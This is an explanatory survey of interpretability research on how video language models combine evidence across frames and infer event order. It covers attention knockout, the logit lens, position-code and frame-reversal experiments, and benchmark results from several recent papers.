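Attention knockout leaves every frame in the input and blocks only chosen attention connections, so it can show where inside the model evidence from separate frames is combined. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) introduced the method to study how text models recall facts, and *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) extended it to models that take images and text. Several research groups have since applied it to video.

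### How attention knockout works

The experimenter chooses a set of target positions *T*, a set of source positions *S* and a set of layers. In those layers, the attention formula gets a second mask, *B*, on top of the causal mask *M*:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M + B\right)v, \qquad B_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } i \in T \text{ and } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

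Position *i* draws information from position *j*. Blocking cross-frame attention stops the patches in each frame from attending to patches in any earlier frame, but they can still attend to patches within their own frame.

Because the mask acts before the softmax, the remaining weights are scaled up so that they still sum to 1. Suppose a patch in frame 5 gives 0.5 of its attention to its own frame, 0.3 to earlier frames and 0.2 to the system prompt. With attention to the earlier frames blocked, its own frame gets 0.71 and the prompt 0.29. *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking* (2026), which looks for the attention heads that help a model locate a moment in a video, sets the weights to zero after the softmax instead. In this example, the other weights would stay at 0.5 and 0.2, so the patch would receive less information in total. Because of this difference, effect sizes from the two methods aren't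 directly comparable.

Blocking attention in a single layer usually has little effect. Each layer adds its output to a position's vector instead of replacing it (a residual connection), so a patch that can't draw on frame 4 in layer 10 can often get the same information in layer 9 or 11. In *Map the Flow*, Kim and colleagues therefore block nine layers at once, centred on the layer they are testing. To test layer 10, they block layers 6 to 14, then move the window by one layer to test the next. A one-layer window barely changed the answer's probability, while windows of 5, 9 and 13 layers all clearly lowered it. But a wide window locates the effect less precisely, since a drop in probability when testing layer 10 could come from blocking any of the nine layers.

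They report the effect as a relative change in the probability of the model's original answer:

$$\text{change} = \frac{p_{\text{knockout}} - p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{base}}} \times 100$$

If blocking lowers the probability of "off" from 0.80 to 0.20, the relative change is −75 percent, which is the same effect as the 1.39 drop in log-probability in the earlier example. A large relative change doesn't necessarily change the answer, because every other option may still be less likely.

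A small change after blocking attention between two positions in one layer is harder to interpret than a large one, because information may already have passed between them in an earlier layer. *Dissecting Recall* describes this as a limitation of the method.

### Five tasks about time

*Map the Flow*, which Kim and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, uses five tasks from TVBench. They kept only the questions the model answered correctly, so that they would not be tracing lucky guesses or basic misunderstandings. They then blocked cross-frame attention in the first or second half of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's 32 layers and counted how many of these correct answers the model lost:

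| Task | Example question | Options in the example | Loss, layers 1–16 blocked (points) | Loss, layers 17–32 blocked (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Antonym | Is the person putting on a jacket or taking it off? | 2 | 24.1 | 0.5 |
| Action Sequence | What did the person do first? | 2 | 20.2 | 0.7 |
| Scene Transition | In which order do two scenes appear? | 2 | 18.0 | 0.8 |
| Moving Direction | Which way does the gray cube move? | 4 | 44.8 | 1.7 |
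| Object Count | How many metal objects are moving when the video begins? | 4 | 60.8 | 1.2 |

The losses in the first half are large, and some of the new answers reverse the old ones. When asked to answer freely, the model changed its answer from "stand up" to "sit on a chair" in one case, and in another it changed the direction of a purple sphere from right to left.

The number of answer options explains part of the spread between tasks. Accuracy on these questions starts at 100 percent by construction, so if blocking reduced the model to guessing, accuracy would fall by about 50 points with two options and 75 with four. The actual fall was 36 to 48 percent of that maximum on the three two-option tasks, 60 percent on Moving Direction and 81 percent on Object Count. The model still did better than guessing on all five tasks, perhaps because the question's words could attend to each frame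 separately, or because some of the answers depend less on time than intended.

Selecting only questions the model answered correctly also means that any disturbance can only lower accuracy. The second half of the layers provides a useful check, because the same kind of blocking there lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Kim and colleagues also extended the block gradually, from the first layer forward and from the last layer backward. Accuracy fell substantially only when the block reached the early-to-middle layers, so it is unlikely that much information crosses between frames in later layers.

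They ran the moving-window test on the same model before and after video training, which used 874,000 video examples for three epochs (passes through the data). The earlier version had been trained only on still images. Blocking cross-frame attention hardly affected it on most tasks, so the dependence on other frames appears to come from the video training. The comparison is weaker if each version is tested only on questions it answered correctly. An image-only model will get many two-option questions right by chance, and blocking cross-frame attention removes no evidence that those answers relied on.

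Kim and colleagues also examined wrong answers on Action Antonym and Moving Direction. In some cases, blocking cross-frame attention made the wrong option less likely, which suggests that the model had combined the frames incorrectly. In others, it made the wrong option more likely, which is consistent with the model relying on how single frames look. Information then appeared to pass from the video to the text in much the same way as in correct answers. The errors therefore seem to begin in how the model represents the video, although this analysis covers only two of the tasks.

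### From the frames to the answer

The same method can block the question from attending to the video, or the last position, where the model computes its answer, from attending to the question. These are the results for another model in the study, Mini-InternVL-4B after video training, on Action Antonym. Each figure is the average change in the answer's probability, in percent, over five neighbouring layers:

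| Layers | Frames can't attend to earlier frames | Question can't attend to the video | Last position can't attend to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | −11.1 | −24.4 | −1.3 |
| 11–15 | −11.5 | −35.0 | −5.9 |
| 16–20 | −3.3 | −15.9 | −30.8 |
| 21–25 | 0.0 | −1.3 | −46.8 |
| 26–30 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −14.1 |

Kim and colleagues describe a sequence in which information passes between frames, then from the frames to the question, and finally from the question to the last position. The table supports the last step most clearly. The first two steps overlap, since most of the damage from blocking either one occurs in layers 6 to 15, though the exchange between frames fades in earlier layers than the transfer from the video to the question.

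The depth varies between models. In VideoLLaMA3-7B, which has 28 layers, blocking cross-frame attention in the first five layers lowered the probability by 65 percent, and blocking it in the next five lowered it by 61 percent. "Early-to-middle" describes all four models fairly well, but an exact layer number from one can't be assumed to hold for another.

In *Map the Flow*, blocking the last position from attending to the video had little effect, so the visual evidence mostly reaches that position through the text. *CircuitProbe* (2025) also cuts direct connections from visual tokens to the answer position in LLaVA-NeXT models, and reports that surrounding context contributes in early-to-middle layers and the object in middle-to-late layers. The direct route may therefore matter more for some tasks than *Map the Flow* suggests.

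Three newer models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2.5-8B) also pass the decisive information to the last position fairly late. In *Before It Fades*, Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026) stopped the last position from attending to anything before it, one layer at a time, and found the largest drop in the middle-to-late layers. This blocks attention to both the question and the video, so the experiment shows where the transfer happens but not what information the model transfers.

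### Reading intermediate layers as words

Knockout shows that a connection matters but not what information passes along it. To find out, Kim and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-predicting step to a vector from an earlier layer. The model normally uses that step at the end of the network to turn the last position's vector into probabilities for the next word. Applied to a patch's vector in layer 12, the step gives the word closest to what that vector represents.

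They applied it to every visual token in every layer of LLaVA-NeXT-13B on the Action Sequence videos and counted how often 19 "spatial" words (such as *door*, *laptop* and *sandwich*) and 13 "temporal" words (such as *open*, *throw* and *sit*) appeared. Spatial words appeared in very early layers, and temporal words from the middle layers onward. The temporal words mostly appeared on patches that weren't already identified with an object.

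This fits the idea that a model first identifies objects and then what is happening to them. It is weaker evidence that the model has combined the frames, because a single frame of someone on a chair is enough to suggest *sit*, and one frame can also show *hold* and *on*. A stronger test would count opposites such as *open* and *close* in clips where only frame order distinguishes them.

The attention maps come closer to such a test. In one clip of moving shapes, the word "begins" in the question attended to the blue sphere at the start, and "ends" attended to the sphere and a green square at the end. When cross-frame attention was blocked, both words attended mainly to patches near them in the input sequence. Cross-frame attention therefore seems to help the model link the question to the right moment, but these maps are individual examples and don't show what effect the attention has.

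### Keeping only the important connections

If the model depends on a few attention routes, it should still work when the others are cut. Kim and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-NeXT-7B by keeping cross-frame attention only in layers 6 to 15, the question's attention to the video only in layers 6 to 20, and the last position's attention to the question only in layers 16 to 25. They cut the last position's direct attention to the video in every layer. This suppressed 58 percent of the model's attention connections, leaving 10.8 million of 25.7 million.

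| Model | Connections kept | TVBench: all / selected / random | TOMATO: all / selected / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 42% | 51.5 / 51.2 / 40.1 | 30.2 / 29.2 / 23.1 |
| Mini-InternVL-4B | 40% | 56.0 / 56.0 / 41.0 | 32.2 / 31.2 / 25.9 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 58% | 55.2 / 57.2 / 22.2 | 28.0 / 28.7 / 13.9 |

The figures are percent accuracy with all connections, with only the selected connections, and with the same number of randomly chosen connections. LLaVA-NeXT-13B showed the same pattern. Kim and colleagues chose the layers using only the Action Antonym results, so the scores on TOMATO, a separate benchmark on time in video, provide more independent confirmation.

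The random control is easy to beat. With random cuts, VideoLLaMA3 scored 22.2 percent on TVBench, below chance for four options, so the cuts probably damaged its ability to answer at all. A harder control would keep the same kinds of connection but in the wrong layers. With 1,152 visual tokens, there are 8.0 million connections among them in the last 12 layers and another 5.8 million between frames in layers 1 to 5 and 16 to 20. Together these make up more than nine-tenths of the connections the experiment removed, which were 58 percent of all connections. The test therefore mainly confirms that attention among visual tokens matters little late in the network.

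With only the selected connections, LLaVA-NeXT-7B also did nearly as well on LongVideoBench, a benchmark of longer videos, scoring 45.5 percent instead of 46.1. But the model received only eight frames of each video, so there may have been little evidence to combine. When Kim and colleagues gave VideoLLaMA3 either 8 or 24 frames on that benchmark, the same layers mattered, but the drops from blocking attention were smaller than on short clips. They suggest this is because long-video questions need fewer of the frames and contain more descriptive text for the model to rely on.

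### How the prompt affects where evidence is combined

In the multiple-choice prompts of *Map the Flow*, most of the information that reached the last position came from the words of the correct option. Blocking attention to the rest of the question made little difference. Blocking attention to the wrong option raised the correct one's probability, presumably because the two no longer competed.

Information from the video took different routes to the correct option depending on the task. In Action Antonym, Action Sequence and Scene Transition, it mostly went directly from the video to the option. In Moving Direction and Object Count, it went first to the question and then to the option. Questions in these last two tasks name an object, such as the gray cube, while the options contain only directions or numbers, so the model has to find the object before it can evaluate the options.

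Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, also place the integration mainly at the answer options. Their task is to choose between two Italian sentences about a video, a correct caption and a slightly altered one (a "foil"). One pair says that a girl is upset because of a cockroach, or because of a loud noise. The data contain 1,600 pairs for each of three topics (space, cause and time), based on 100 videos with 16 frames each. Testa and colleagues stopped parts of the prompt from attending to the video in all layers at once and compared the probabilities of the two sentences. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last row, which removes the video altogether, comes from their rounded accuracies:

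| What can't attend to the video | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, space | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, cause | LLaVA-OneVision 7B, space | LLaVA-OneVision 7B, cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Option A | −5.0 | −7.9 | −7.9 | −8.8 |
| Option B | −2.6 | −4.9 | −6.5 | −8.5 |
| Instruction and both options | −11.8 | −15.5 | −10.6 | −12.6 |
| Response | −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| Everything (no video) | −13 | −19 | −13 | −15 |

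When neither the instruction nor the options can attend to the video, the models lose more than four-fifths as much as they would without any video, even though the response can still attend to every frame. This agrees with the finding in *Map the Flow* that little evidence goes directly from the video to the answer. Among the words in the options, nouns usually depended most on the video.

The instruction had almost no effect, but it only says "Choose the correct description", which names no object or event for the model to look for. This result is therefore compatible with *Map the Flow*, where the questions named an object and did take up visual information.

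The two papers also don't clearly disagree about layers, although Testa and colleagues find the strongest effects in middle-to-late layers. They block attention in every layer and then use the logit lens to read the model's preference at each one. This shows where missing evidence begins to change the preference, which can be well after the layers where that evidence would have reached the options. *Map the Flow* tests more directly when evidence reaches the options, because it blocks a moving window of layers.

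The items about time in *From Vision to Language* are hard to use for this comparison. When scored by whole sentences, the models got 43 and 44 percent of them right, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. On the 523 pairs with "while", they got 13 and 17 percent. When scored by the letter of the option, they got 77 and 73 percent of those same pairs right, so much of the failure seems to come from the probabilities the models assign to different wordings.

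The best evidence on prompt format comes from Kim and colleagues, who removed the answer options, turned the questions into unfinished sentences such as "The gray cube moves to the", and measured the model's prediction of the next word. The information from the video now came together at the last position. As with the options present, cross-frame attention mattered in early-to-middle layers, and the answer's probability rose from around layer 20. The prompt therefore seems to determine which text position collects the evidence, but to have less effect on which layers are involved. This test covers one video model and three tasks. It would also be informative to put the options before the question, because causal attention would then prevent the options from drawing on the question.

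### When blocking attention between frames costs little

Gou, Ma and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about cross-frame attention in *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*. They separated temporal attention (between frames), spatial attention (within a frame) and language-to-video attention (from the text to the frames). They tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on the Video-MME, MVBench and EgoSchema benchmarks, using 32 frames per video. Blocking temporal attention in every layer lowered accuracy only slightly, while blocking language-to-video attention in every layer lowered it to between 48 and 70 percent of the original score.

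They conclude that these models rely more on the text to retrieve evidence from the frames than on exchange between frames. This is hard to reconcile with *Map the Flow*, where blocking cross-frame attention in only half the layers led to losses of 18 to 61 points.

Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how they count answers. Gou and colleagues measure accuracy on all questions, while Kim and colleagues count only those the model originally got right. If a model gets 60 of 100 two-option questions right, and blocking reverses 24 percent of its right answers and 24 percent of its wrong ones, it loses 14.4 correct answers and gains 9.6. Its accuracy on all questions then falls by only 4.8 points, but its accuracy on the questions it originally got right falls by 24 points.

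The benchmarks differ too. TVBench tries to exclude questions that a single frame can answer, whereas VideoLLaMA3 could answer many EgoSchema questions even when every frame was black. Kim and colleagues found a similar contrast within Video-MME, where blocking cross-frame attention clearly hurt action recognition but had a much smaller and less consistent effect on spatial questions. The difference in benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because MVBench also contains tasks about the order of actions. An experiment could separate the two explanations by blocking temporal attention in the models Gou and colleagues used, testing them on the TVBench questions, and scoring all the answers as well as the correct ones.

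*Causality Matters* (Shi, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on TempCompass, a benchmark about speed, direction and the order of events, blocking attention in five layers at a time. Blocking attention between frames lowered the probability of the correct answer by 4 to 6 points, with the largest effect near layer 10. Blocking the question's attention to the frames had its largest effect near layer 15, where one task lost more than 10 points. The question's attention to the frames mattered more, as Gou and colleagues found, but attention between frames also mattered, and in earlier layers, as in *Map the Flow*.

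All three studies found that removing access to the visual tokens in the later layers has little effect. Gou and colleagues found little loss when they blocked the text from attending to the video after the first 60 percent of the layers. Shi and colleagues discarded all visual tokens in layers 20 to 28, the last part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points.

### Credit to a position and credit to a frame

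If frames exchange information before the text attends to them, the visual tokens of frame 8 may contain evidence from frame 5. Shi and colleagues tested this by letting the question attend to only one frame at a time within their five-layer window. In the multiple-choice task, the correct answer's probability fell by more than 8 points when the question could attend only to the first frame, but typically by less than 2 points when it could attend only to the last.

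This result alone doesn't prove that the last frame's tokens carry evidence from earlier frames, because the last frame also shows how an action ended, which may be enough to answer some questions. The losses from blocking cross-frame attention make it more likely that they do, since they show that these tokens normally gain something from earlier frames. However, the tokens don't collect all the earlier evidence. When Shi and colleagues limited the question's attention to the last frame throughout layers 10 to 20, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.2 points across TempCompass and NExT-QA.

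Later frames seem to draw directly on much earlier ones, so evidence doesn't have to pass through every frame in between. When Shi and colleagues let each patch attend only to the same area of the picture in all earlier frames, the probability of the correct answer fell by less than 1 point. It fell further when each frame could attend only to the one immediately before it, although the last frame could attend to about 300 earlier tokens in both cases.

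So in frame attribution, the score for a token position doesn't by itself measure how much the picture at that position matters. Suppose the jacket comes off in frame 5 and the tokens of frame 8 take in that evidence. Blocking the text from frame 8 might lower the probability of "off" from 0.80 to 0.30, a change of −62.5 percent. Replacing frame 8 with a copy of frame 7 might lower it only to 0.75, or −6.25 percent, because the copy sits in the same position and can still collect the evidence from frame 5. In this example, the model uses the tokens at the eighth position but barely needs the eighth picture.

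Because causal attention lets later frames draw on earlier ones but not the reverse, any method that adds up attention or knockout effects by position will tend to credit late frames with information that came from earlier ones. To measure the contribution of frame 5 in an eight-frame video, for example, an experimenter can change the frame's pixels before the model encodes them, or block every later position, including frames 6 to 8, from attending to its tokens in all layers.

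Some models mix frames before the language model processes them. Qwen2.5-VL merges neighbouring frames in pairs, so the eight frames that Shi and colleagues sampled became four groups of tokens. Attribution to those tokens cannot separate the two frames in a group.

The same problem can arise with separate photographs. *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gave models three captions to choose from, including one that merged the content of different images. The models favoured the correct caption when shown a single image, but the merged caption became more likely when they were shown several, and the preferences of Qwen2.5-VL-3B moved close to chance. The paper attributes this to attention between the images. That is plausible, but a model that misidentifies which image the question refers to could make the same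 mistakes.

### From layers to written text

Most of these experiments measure a single next token, with no reasoning trace, so they locate integration by layer and not by reasoning step.

One experiment in *Map the Flow* does follow the model as it writes. Kim and colleagues asked open questions about videos and measured the probability of each verb in the model's answer, such as "swings" and "runs" in "A boy swings a bat and runs to the bases". For the first verb, the visual evidence came mainly through the question. Over the three verbs they examined, more of it came through the words the model had already written, and the direct contributions of the video and the question shrank.

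These answers are short descriptions, and a model may attend back to the frames differently when it writes a reasoning trace. An experimenter could extend the test to reasoning traces with teacher forcing, blocking either cross-frame attention or the text's access to the video separately for each reasoning step.

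## How models tell the order of events

Suppose a clip of eight frames shows a door opening. Played backward, the same frames show it closing. Both clips contain exactly the same pictures, but the question "Is the door opening or closing?" has a different answer for each. A model that only added up the support from each picture would compute the same total for both:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i f(x_i)$$

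To tell the clips apart, the model needs a term that depends on a picture's place in the sequence, $f(x_i, i)$, or on which of two pictures came earlier, $g(x_i, x_j)$ with $i < j$. A list of frame scores shows neither kind of term. For both clips, it could reasonably give the highest scores to the frames showing the closed door and the open door. This is joint evidence that depends on the order of the frames as well as on which frames are combined.

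A model can get the order of frames from several sources. Language models use position codes, which adjust each token's query and key according to the token's place in the sequence. The causal mask also lets tokens from later frames attend to earlier frames, but not the reverse. A vision encoder that processes several frames together can record their order in the visual tokens, and some models receive timestamps as text.

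### Position codes and the causal mask

Shi and colleagues (August 2025, later published at AAAI) tested how much position codes matter for questions about time. Their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has codes designed for video, with separate numbers for time, height and width. Removing the codes from the first layer lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 percentage points, while removing them from any one later layer typically changed it by less than 2.

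They then shuffled the position numbers in the first layer, either for the video or for the question. In a separate comparison, they changed all layers at once. One version reversed the time numbers and left the frames in place. The other reversed the frames but let each one keep its original number, so a model that read the order from the numbers would still find the original order. The AAAI version of the paper by Shi and colleagues gives these changes in the probability of the correct answer, in points:

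| TempCompass task | Video numbers shuffled, layer 1 | Question numbers shuffled, layer 1 | Video numbers reversed, all layers | Frames reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −0.1 | −16.3 | −1.4 | −8.8 |
| Multiple choice | +0.1 | −53.1 | −1.8 | −15.5 |
| Caption matching | −0.1 | −43.9 | −1.1 | −10.1 |
| Choosing a caption | 0.0 | −20.2 | −1.7 | −8.2 |

The large loss in the first layer therefore comes from the question, because its words stop making sense out of order. For the video, reversing the frames hurt performance five to nine times as much as reversing their numbers.

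Shi and colleagues argue that the model gets the order from the causal mask. Take the picture of the open door. In the opening clip it comes last, so its patches can draw on the closed door. In the closing clip it comes first and has no earlier frame to draw on. Its vector after one layer is roughly

$$h_t = x_t + \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj} v_j$$

where *a* is the attention weight and *v* the value. The sum contains different frames in the two clips, so the vectors differ even without position codes. One layer can't record the order of the earlier frames among themselves, because a sum is the same in any order. But by the second layer, each of those frames has a vector that depends on what came before it, so deeper layers can distinguish longer sequences. This fits their finding that blocking attention between frames does the most harm near layer 10.

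### Have the experiments excluded other sources?

Removing position codes one layer at a time is a weak test, because the other 27 layers still have theirs. Reversing the position numbers in every layer is a much better test, and its result makes it unlikely that this model mainly uses those numbers to order the frames.

The vision encoder is harder to rule out as a source of order information. Reversing the frames before Qwen2.5-VL merges them in pairs also reverses the order within each pair, and the merged tokens may encode that order. If they do, causal masking would explain only part of the effect.

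None of these experiments changes the mask. One could let the patches attend to later frames instead of earlier ones, but the model was never trained that way and might stop working. Blocking attention between frames and then reversing the frames would be safer. If the reversal no longer affects the answer, the order must have come through that attention. If it still does, the order may be reaching the question's words directly from the frames.

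Shi and colleagues also tested yes-or-no questions whose answer changes when the clip runs backward. They reversed the clips and again let the question attend to only one group of frames at a time. The last group had preserved the answer best in the original order, but it did worst in the reversed clips, where the first group even raised the probability of the labelled answer. Reversing the position numbers as well made no difference. They conclude that the model makes an inference from order and doesn't just collect visual content.

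But the content of individual frames could produce the same pattern if the labelled answer is still the one for the original clip. The example question asks whether a background changes from blue to yellow. A yellow frame makes "yes" more likely in any position, and reversing the clip moves that frame from last to first. Repeating the test with attention between frames blocked would distinguish between the two explanations.

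The effect of reversal is also modest. If a model followed the order of frames closely, playing the door clip backward should lower the probability of "opening" from near 1 to near 0. The average drop was 8 to 15 points. These figures understate the effect on questions about order, because TempCompass also includes questions whose answers don't change under reversal, such as those about speed. Even so, the drop is small enough that many answers may hardly depend on frame order.

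### Temporal identifiers on object words

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked whether order information reaches the text by looking for it in the vectors of object words. Most of their experiments use single images, where they found that the vector of an object's word contains a component for the object's location. They then looked for a similar component for time, which they call a temporal ID.

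They made synthetic eight-frame videos in which objects appear at different times, and recorded the vector of the object's word in the question at a middle layer. Call this vector $\phi(o,t)$ for object *o* appearing in frame *t*. Subtracting the object's average over all times removes most of what the word means, and averaging over *N* objects leaves the part that depends on time:

$$\Delta(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\left[\phi(o,t) - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{s=1}^{8}\phi(o,s)\right]$$

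The average difference between later and earlier IDs across all 28 pairs of frames gives a direction for time. Along this direction, the vector for the word "before" is closer to the early frames than the vector for "after" is.

To test whether the IDs affect answers, Kang and colleagues ran LLaVA-Video on real MVBench videos played forward and backward. They copied vectors from the backward run into the forward run at one layer, then let the forward run continue. A score of 0 means the answer's probability did not change, and 1 means it reached its value for the backward video. Copying only the vectors for the object words affected the answer around the middle layers, although the results were noisier than for images. In the image version, copying the patch vectors affected the answer in early layers, and copying the text vectors affected it in later ones. In a narrow band of layers between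 them, copying the object words alone could change the answer.

They also added IDs directly to object words in LLaVA-Video. Later IDs moved the answer toward "after" and earlier IDs toward "before". This shows that the model can use such a signal, but the intervention was strong, with IDs scaled to five times the length of the word's own vector. The video experiment needs a random-vector control like the one in the image experiments, where random vectors of the same size as the location IDs reversed 29.5 percent of answers, compared with nearly two-thirds for the IDs themselves.

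The IDs of VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2.5 are also arranged by time, but in all three models the last frame or frames lie far from the rest. Kang and colleagues suggest this is because training questions often require only the end of a video. This gap also affects the time direction, which is averaged over all pairs of frames. The first and last frames count seven times as much in that average as the two in the middle, so the direction may largely separate the end of the clip from everything else.

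LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3 receive timing information as text before the video, while Qwen2.5 has explicit time codes. Similar IDs appear in all three, which fits Shi and colleagues' conclusion that order doesn't depend on special position codes. This doesn't show that the order comes from the causal mask, because it could also come from the timing text.

A temporal ID records when an object appears. If a door is visible in every frame, there is no particular time to attach to the word "door", so the model would have to attach times to "open" and "closed" instead. Kang and colleagues found something similar for location. When two objects differed in colour, copying the colour words changed the answer, but copying the object word in their example did not. Nobody has run the same kind of experiment on changing states in a video.

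### Adding up frames without representing the change

*CircuitProbe*, first released in July 2025 and revised in March 2026, however, finds behaviour consistent with models describing each frame separately and accumulating the results, with more weight on recent frames, instead of representing the change itself. Part of the evidence comes from using the logit lens to read visual tokens as words. In a clip of someone standing up, words related to sitting persisted after the movement had begun, and words related to standing replaced them only gradually.

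The other part comes from reordering frames. *CircuitProbe* uses questions from STAR, a benchmark about everyday activities, and keeps only those the model originally answered correctly. These are the percentages still correct after each change:

| Model | Frames reversed | Nearby frames swapped | Frames shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, video-trained | 54.4 | 97.0 | 79.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, image-trained | 53.6 | 97.4 | 82.4 |
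| Qwen2.5-VL | 79.4 | 89.6 | 89.1 |

A model that ignored order would score 100 percent in every column. But a model can be sensitive to order without representing a change. Suppose it scores each of eight frames −1 if a door is closed and +1 if it is open, then adds the scores with weights from 1 to 8, so that later frames count more. If the door opens halfway through, the total is −(1+2+3+4) + (5+6+7+8) = 16. The reversed clip gives −16, so the sign separates opening from closing. Swapping the two middle frames only lowers the total to 14. However, a door that stays open throughout gives 36, so the model would classify it as opening with even more confidence than the door that does open.

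The table fits this account, but it also fits a model that compares pairs of frames. Reversal puts every pair in the wrong order, while a random shuffle reverses half of the pairs on average. Shuffling should therefore lower accuracy about half as much as reversal, to 77, 77 and 90 percent in the three models. The measured values are 79, 82 and 89 percent. Clips in which nothing changes would be a better test, because only a model that keeps a running total would mistake an open door for one that is opening.

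Reversing the video also hurt performance on questions about which object someone handled as much as on questions about sequence. The video-trained LLaVA-OneVision kept 52.9 percent of its correct answers on object questions and 57.0 percent on sequence questions. This may be partly because picking something up can look like putting it down when the video runs backward. Another possible explanation is that the model relies heavily on the last frames, whatever the question.

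In Qwen2.5-VL, swapping nearby frames did as much harm as shuffling all of them. A local swap may disturb the merged frame pairs, which would support the suspicion that some order information enters before the language model.

*CircuitProbe* also identifies "temporal" attention heads and amplifies them, which raised Qwen2.5-VL's TempCompass accuracy from 73.6 to 76.0 percent with 16 frames and from 74.6 to 75.4 percent with 32. It selects heads partly by the effective number of frames they attend to, $1/\sum_t p_t^2$, where $p_t$ is the share of a head's video attention on frame *t*. Reversing the order of the shares changes neither this number nor the paper's measure of how far the attention spreads over time. The heads collect evidence from many frames, but the selection doesn't show that they distinguish earlier frames from later ones.

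This finding is consistent with the temporal IDs. Visual tokens could hold separate descriptions of each frame while the model uses the word naming an object to store when that object appeared. Neither study shows that the model represents the change from closed to open.

### From the encoder to the language model

In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) followed order information through the parts of a model using the simplest question about order, whether a clip is playing forward or backward. Their test videos show events that can't naturally happen in reverse. People answer correctly 89.2 percent of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two commercial models that have since been superseded, scored 52.6 and 59.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

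Han and colleagues first trained a small classifier (a probe) to read the direction of time from the output of a fixed vision encoder. The probe reached 88.8 percent accuracy on V-JEPA-H, which processes frames together, but 50.0 percent on DINOv2, an image encoder, and 50.7 percent on the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers conclude that encoders working frame by frame fail to encode the direction of time.

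Part of this result is inevitable because the probe classifies a weighted sum of the encoder's vectors. DINOv2 produces the same vectors for a frame regardless of its position in the clip, so the forward and backward clips have the same sum, and training cannot raise the probe above chance. The language model still receives the frames in order, although no individual vector encodes that order.

Information can also disappear in the projector, which converts the encoder's output into visual tokens. Some models use a Q-Former, in which a fixed number of learned queries collect information from the whole video. Han and colleagues compared it with two simpler networks, one that averages over neighbouring time steps and one that keeps all 16. They used InternVideo2, a video encoder, and trained the projector and language model to answer the forward-or-backward question:

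| Projector | Accuracy, 256 visual tokens | Accuracy, 1,024 visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Q-Former | near 50% | near 50% |
| Simple network, time steps pooled | 78.8% | 91.8% |
| Simple network, all time steps kept | 92.0% | 95.1% |

The Q-Former loses the direction even when the encoder captures it and the model is trained on the task. Keeping time steps matters most when time and space must share few tokens.

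Training an encoder to match video with text also makes direction harder to read. A probe on InternVideo2's last layer reached 81.1 percent before this training and 49.5 percent after it. The loss occurs late in the network, since direction was still clear in the middle layers of both versions. Some of the information remains, because a language model still reached 82.6 percent from the text-matched encoder with a projector that kept all time steps and forward-and-backward training.

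The language model also matters. Han and colleagues combined Qwen2.5-7B with the better encoder and projector and trained it on about a million general examples, and the combined model scored 50.7 percent. Adding examples of forward and backward videos raised the score to 98.1 percent, above human accuracy, so a good encoder and projector were not enough without training on the task. The gains on other questions about time were much smaller, at most 6.0 points on a test of direction and 1.3 points on TVBench.

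These results change an earlier conclusion about where models fail. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Temporal Reasoning Transfer from Text to Video* that the language model was the bottleneck. They made artificial videos, for example by joining clips of a person, a cat and a flower in different orders. Probes on the visual tokens exceeded 90 percent accuracy in most cases, while the full models, LongVA-7B and VILA-8B, struggled to reach 70 percent. Their language models also did poorly when given written descriptions of the frames, and were no better than chance on gradual changes such as brightening. Language models with over 70 billion parameters did much better on the same descriptions, so the descriptions did contain the answers. Training LongVA on text alone raised its TempCompass accuracy by 5.3 points.

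Li and colleagues' probe was a recurrent network that read the frames one after another, so it could use their order even if no single vector recorded it, which Han and colleagues' probe could not do. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict over frame-by-frame encoders. The videos also differed, and recognising that a cat came before a flower is much easier than judging whether a movement is physically possible. The 2024 finding still seems right for models that receive clearly different frames in sequence. It doesn't hold for every design, because a Q-Former or a text-matched encoder can make order hard to recover before the language model starts processing.

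Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026) also argue in *SPOD* that models contain more information about time than they use. In the middle layers of three video models, frames at scene changes were about 2.8 times as distinctive as other frames. Their measure compares each frame with all the others regardless of sequence, so it shows that the models register a change, but it can't show whether they register which state came first. The method then builds a set of directions from the differences between successive frames. Reversing the frame order only changes the signs of these differences, so the set of directions stays the same. Improvements from strengthening these directions are therefore better evidence that the models detect change than that they know its order.

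### Answers that stay the same when the frames move

Yang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *INFACT*, tested 14 models on questions that require the correct order, with 16 frames per video. They shuffled or reversed the frames and counted how many originally correct answers changed:

$$\text{temporal sensitivity} = \frac{\text{correct before, different after}}{\text{correct before}}$$

On questions that people can check against the video, shuffling or reversing the frames made models lose between 1% (PLLaVA-13B) and 54% (Gemini 3 Flash) of their correct answers, averaged over the two changes. GPT-5.1 lost 32%, and Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model, lost 27%. Most models kept at least three-quarters of their correct answers, even though those answers were supposed to depend on the order of the frames. Using up to 32 frames didn't consistently help.

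Other questions required outside knowledge, such as whether the steps of a procedure appear in a valid order. On these questions, eight of the twelve open models scored zero for both shuffling and reversal. GPT-5.1 scored 0.40 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.72.

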